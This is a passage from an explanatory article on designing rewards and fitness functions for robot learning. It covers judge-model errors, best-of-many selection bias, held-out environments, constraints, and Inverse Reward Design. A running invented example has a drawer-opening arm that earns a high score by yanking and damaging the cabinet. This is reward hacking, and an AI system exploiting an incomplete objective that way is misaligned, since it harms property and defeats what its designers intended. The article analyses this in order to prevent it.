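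*AI Finds A Way* notes that the problem becomes more complex when the evaluator is another machine. In the *Bird's-Eye View* study, a vision-language model scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the clips themselves, and they then rendered them again from better angles. They also found that some written task descriptions were inaccurate.

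On policies with high benchmark scores, the model's completion ratings differed from those scores by an average of about 0.42, almost twice as much as on other policies. For human raters, the average difference stayed near 0.23 at every score level. Some of the model's apparent error may come from the benchmark, which sometimes gave high scores to odd behaviour. But if the model really is worse at judging good policies, a search that relies on it will choose less reliably as its policies improve.

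### The winning score is partly luck

Even a complete fitness function gives a noisy score when the search tests each policy on only a few rollouts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a search tries 80 rewards, as many as one Eureka search. Every resulting policy truly succeeds half the time, and the search tests each one on 20 rollouts. The number of successes $X$ for one policy then follows a binomial distribution, and the average best result is

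$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of 80}] = \sum_{k=1}^{20}\Big[1 - \big(1 - P(X \ge k)\big)^{80}\Big] \approx 15.3$$

The highest-scoring of the 80 policies will appear to succeed about 76 per cent of the time, although it is no better than the others. With 100 rollouts per policy, the highest apparent success rate would still be about 62 per cent.

Testing the winner on new rollouts removes the exaggeration, because they weren't used to choose it. With 200 new rollouts, its measured success rate would usually be within 7 percentage points of the true 50 per cent. But retesting the winner doesn't help if the search chose the wrong policy. If one of the 80 policies succeeded 60 per cent of the time and the rest 50 per cent, the search would pick the better one less than one time in ten. A sensible compromise is to retest the best five or ten candidates on new rollouts, choose among them, and test the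 final choice on a third set.

Eureka's final retraining on the winning reward also removes the exaggeration from the search. But Ma and colleagues evaluated each new run at ten points during training and kept the highest score, which introduces a smaller bias of the same kind. If all ten versions of a policy truly succeeded half the time and each had 20 test rollouts, the highest score would average about 67 per cent. The bias in Eureka's results depends on how many rollouts each score used and how much the policies really changed during training. Because the other rewards in the comparison were scored the same way, the bias probably affects the absolute scores more than the differences between methods.

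Retraining also uses $F$, so a reward that trains the arm to yank will do so in all five new runs, and all five will score well.

### Held-out environments as the fitness function

Another way to make $F$ more demanding is to measure it in conditions the policy did not train in. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated bodies. Each policy trained in a single world with normal physics. Its fitness was its average return, under the original reward, in 25 other worlds where two physical properties, such as body mass and floor friction, ranged from a tenth to three times their normal values.

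The search adjusted a shaping term added to the original reward:

$$\hat r_\nu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \nu \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the robot's observations and actions, and $\nu$ gives each one a weight. An evolution strategy proposed 60 sets of weights per round for up to 100 rounds. It saw only the average score from the 25 worlds, never what happened in them. To limit the role of luck, each round used new starting positions. The next round started from the best policy of the current round instead of the best policy so far, which might have owed its score to chance.

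The researchers then tested the final policies in 100 new worlds. They compared them with ordinary training in the single world, and with *domain randomisation*, which trains directly in many worlds (here all 26). The average returns were:

| Task | One world, original reward | All 26 worlds, original reward | One world, reward tuned on 25 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 527 | 907 | 927 |
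| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

The tuned rewards did better than ordinary training on every task, but none of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is less damaging than it sounds, because no result could have been significant with only five runs per method. The smallest p-value the test can give with that many runs is 0.0079, which the first two tasks reached, and the corrected threshold was 0.00625.

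A more serious problem is that the search trained thousands of policies and kept the ones that did best in the 25 worlds. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that some or all of the improvement could come from this selection instead of the new reward. They did not run the same search with the reward unchanged, which would have separated the two effects. They also found that short training runs often ranked the candidate rewards wrongly, which kept the search from converging. Performance dropped sharply when both physical properties went beyond the range used in the search.

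A full search takes 6,000 short training runs, about 490 million steps in all. The drawer arm would need more than nine months of continuous motion to complete them. The experiments also used only dense rewards and no manipulation tasks, so they don't show whether the method helps when success is rare.

For the drawer task, held-out environments with sticky rails, heavier drawers and different handles could expose a policy that works on only one cabinet. They might also discourage yanking if some cabinets tipped so easily that yanking never opened the drawer. But if the test is still whether the drawer is 15 centimetres open, a policy that damages every cabinet can get a perfect score.

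### Adding preferences and constraints

A person watching the arm can object to behaviour that nobody thought to include in $F$. In Ma and colleagues' humanoid experiment, written comments led to a gait that looked safer and more stable. But people can object only to what they can see. A viewer might reject a toppled cabinet, but contact force was hard to judge from the Assistax clips. *Bird's-Eye View* recommends giving a model judge the measurements that matter, such as speed for a running task. Showing force readings beside the video would presumably help human judges too.

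People also agree less about how a robot should move than about whether it succeeded. The correlation of 0.54 between raters on naturalness comes from only 17 clips, but if it is typical, two people could steer the same search towards different behaviour.

Once the designer knows about an omission and can measure it, adding a constraint is more direct. In the invented example, counting a rollout as a success only if the cabinet stays upright lowers the yanking arm's fitness from 0.95 to 0.75 and leaves the gentle arm's at 0.90, so the search picks the gentle arm. The limit must be set carefully. When Luo and colleagues withheld reward if any other object moved by more than a millimetre, nearly every success lost its reward.

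*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) gives two reasons not to rely on constraints alone. Breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a car brakes hard because of an accident ahead, and a list of violations covers only some bad behaviour. The paper uses seven tests for a simulated car, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. A car can pass all seven while following too closely or narrowly missing another vehicle. Similarly, a force limit of 40 newtons would allow an arm to pull with 39 newtons every time and would not stop it from scratching the cabinet.

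### Treating the written reward as evidence

Constraints and preferences add requirements that someone has noticed. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) aims to protect against omitting requirements that nobody has noticed. In the reward design problem, the designer knows the goal and the agent has limitations, whereas here the designer has the limitations. The robot treats the reward it receives as evidence of the intended goal, taking into account the environment the designer had in mind.

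Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the written reward, $w^*$ the weights that describe the intended goal, and $\tilde M$ the environment for which the designer wrote the reward. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in $\tilde M$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\; w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\,\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in $\tilde M$, such as how far each drawer moves, and $\beta$ is how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible goal $w$:

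$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\; w \cdot \tilde\phi\,\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the goal's prior probability. $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so that a goal doesn't become more probable just because it gives every behaviour a high score.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a cabinet with only one drawer, giving 1 for opening it. Nothing in that environment depends on how she values the movement of other drawers, so her reward is no evidence about it. The robot then meets a cabinet with three drawers and has two plans. Plan A opens the middle drawer fully but drags the upper one out too. Plan B leaves the upper drawer alone but opens the middle one only 90 per cent of the way. Their values depend on the unknown weight (all numbers invented):

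| Weight on moving the upper drawer | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.9 |

A robot that took the written reward literally would use a weight of 0 and choose plan A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead compares the plans' worst cases, 0 for A and 0.9 for B, and chooses plan B.

They tested this in a grid world where a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and prefers dirt paths to grass, without considering that there might be lava. The test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. They also did better when lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on another. The method did worse when the designer wrote the reward in terms of a classifier that could recognise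 only dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

One drawback of the method is that the robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an unexpected pot of gold. The set of possible goals must also include something close to the real one, and the experiments covered only goals that are weighted sums of features. Finally, the calculation requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward, which would be very slow for a robot that has to learn each behaviour by trial and error.

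The method protects against situations the designer never considered, but it can't correct her oversights about situations she did consider. In the drawer example, if her own cabinet had three drawers and her reward made the arm drag the upper one out, the method would treat this as evidence that she didn't mind.

He and Dragan address some of these problems with a program that helps the designer revise the reward. It proposes the environment in which a revision would reveal the most about the real goal, shows the designer what the robot would do there, and prompts the designer to revise the reward. They tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution on a simplified driving task. Rewards designed this way led to fewer violations in new environments than rewards revised on random or deliberately crowded scenes. Some of the most useful scenes were nearly empty roads that a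 designer might not have thought to test.

For the drawer robot, such a program might propose a cabinet with a loose upper drawer or a vase on top. It would still need a simulator that can generate these scenes, and the designer would have to notice what went wrong. If the simulator doesn't model scratches, for example, none of these scenes will show that the gripper scratches the cabinet.
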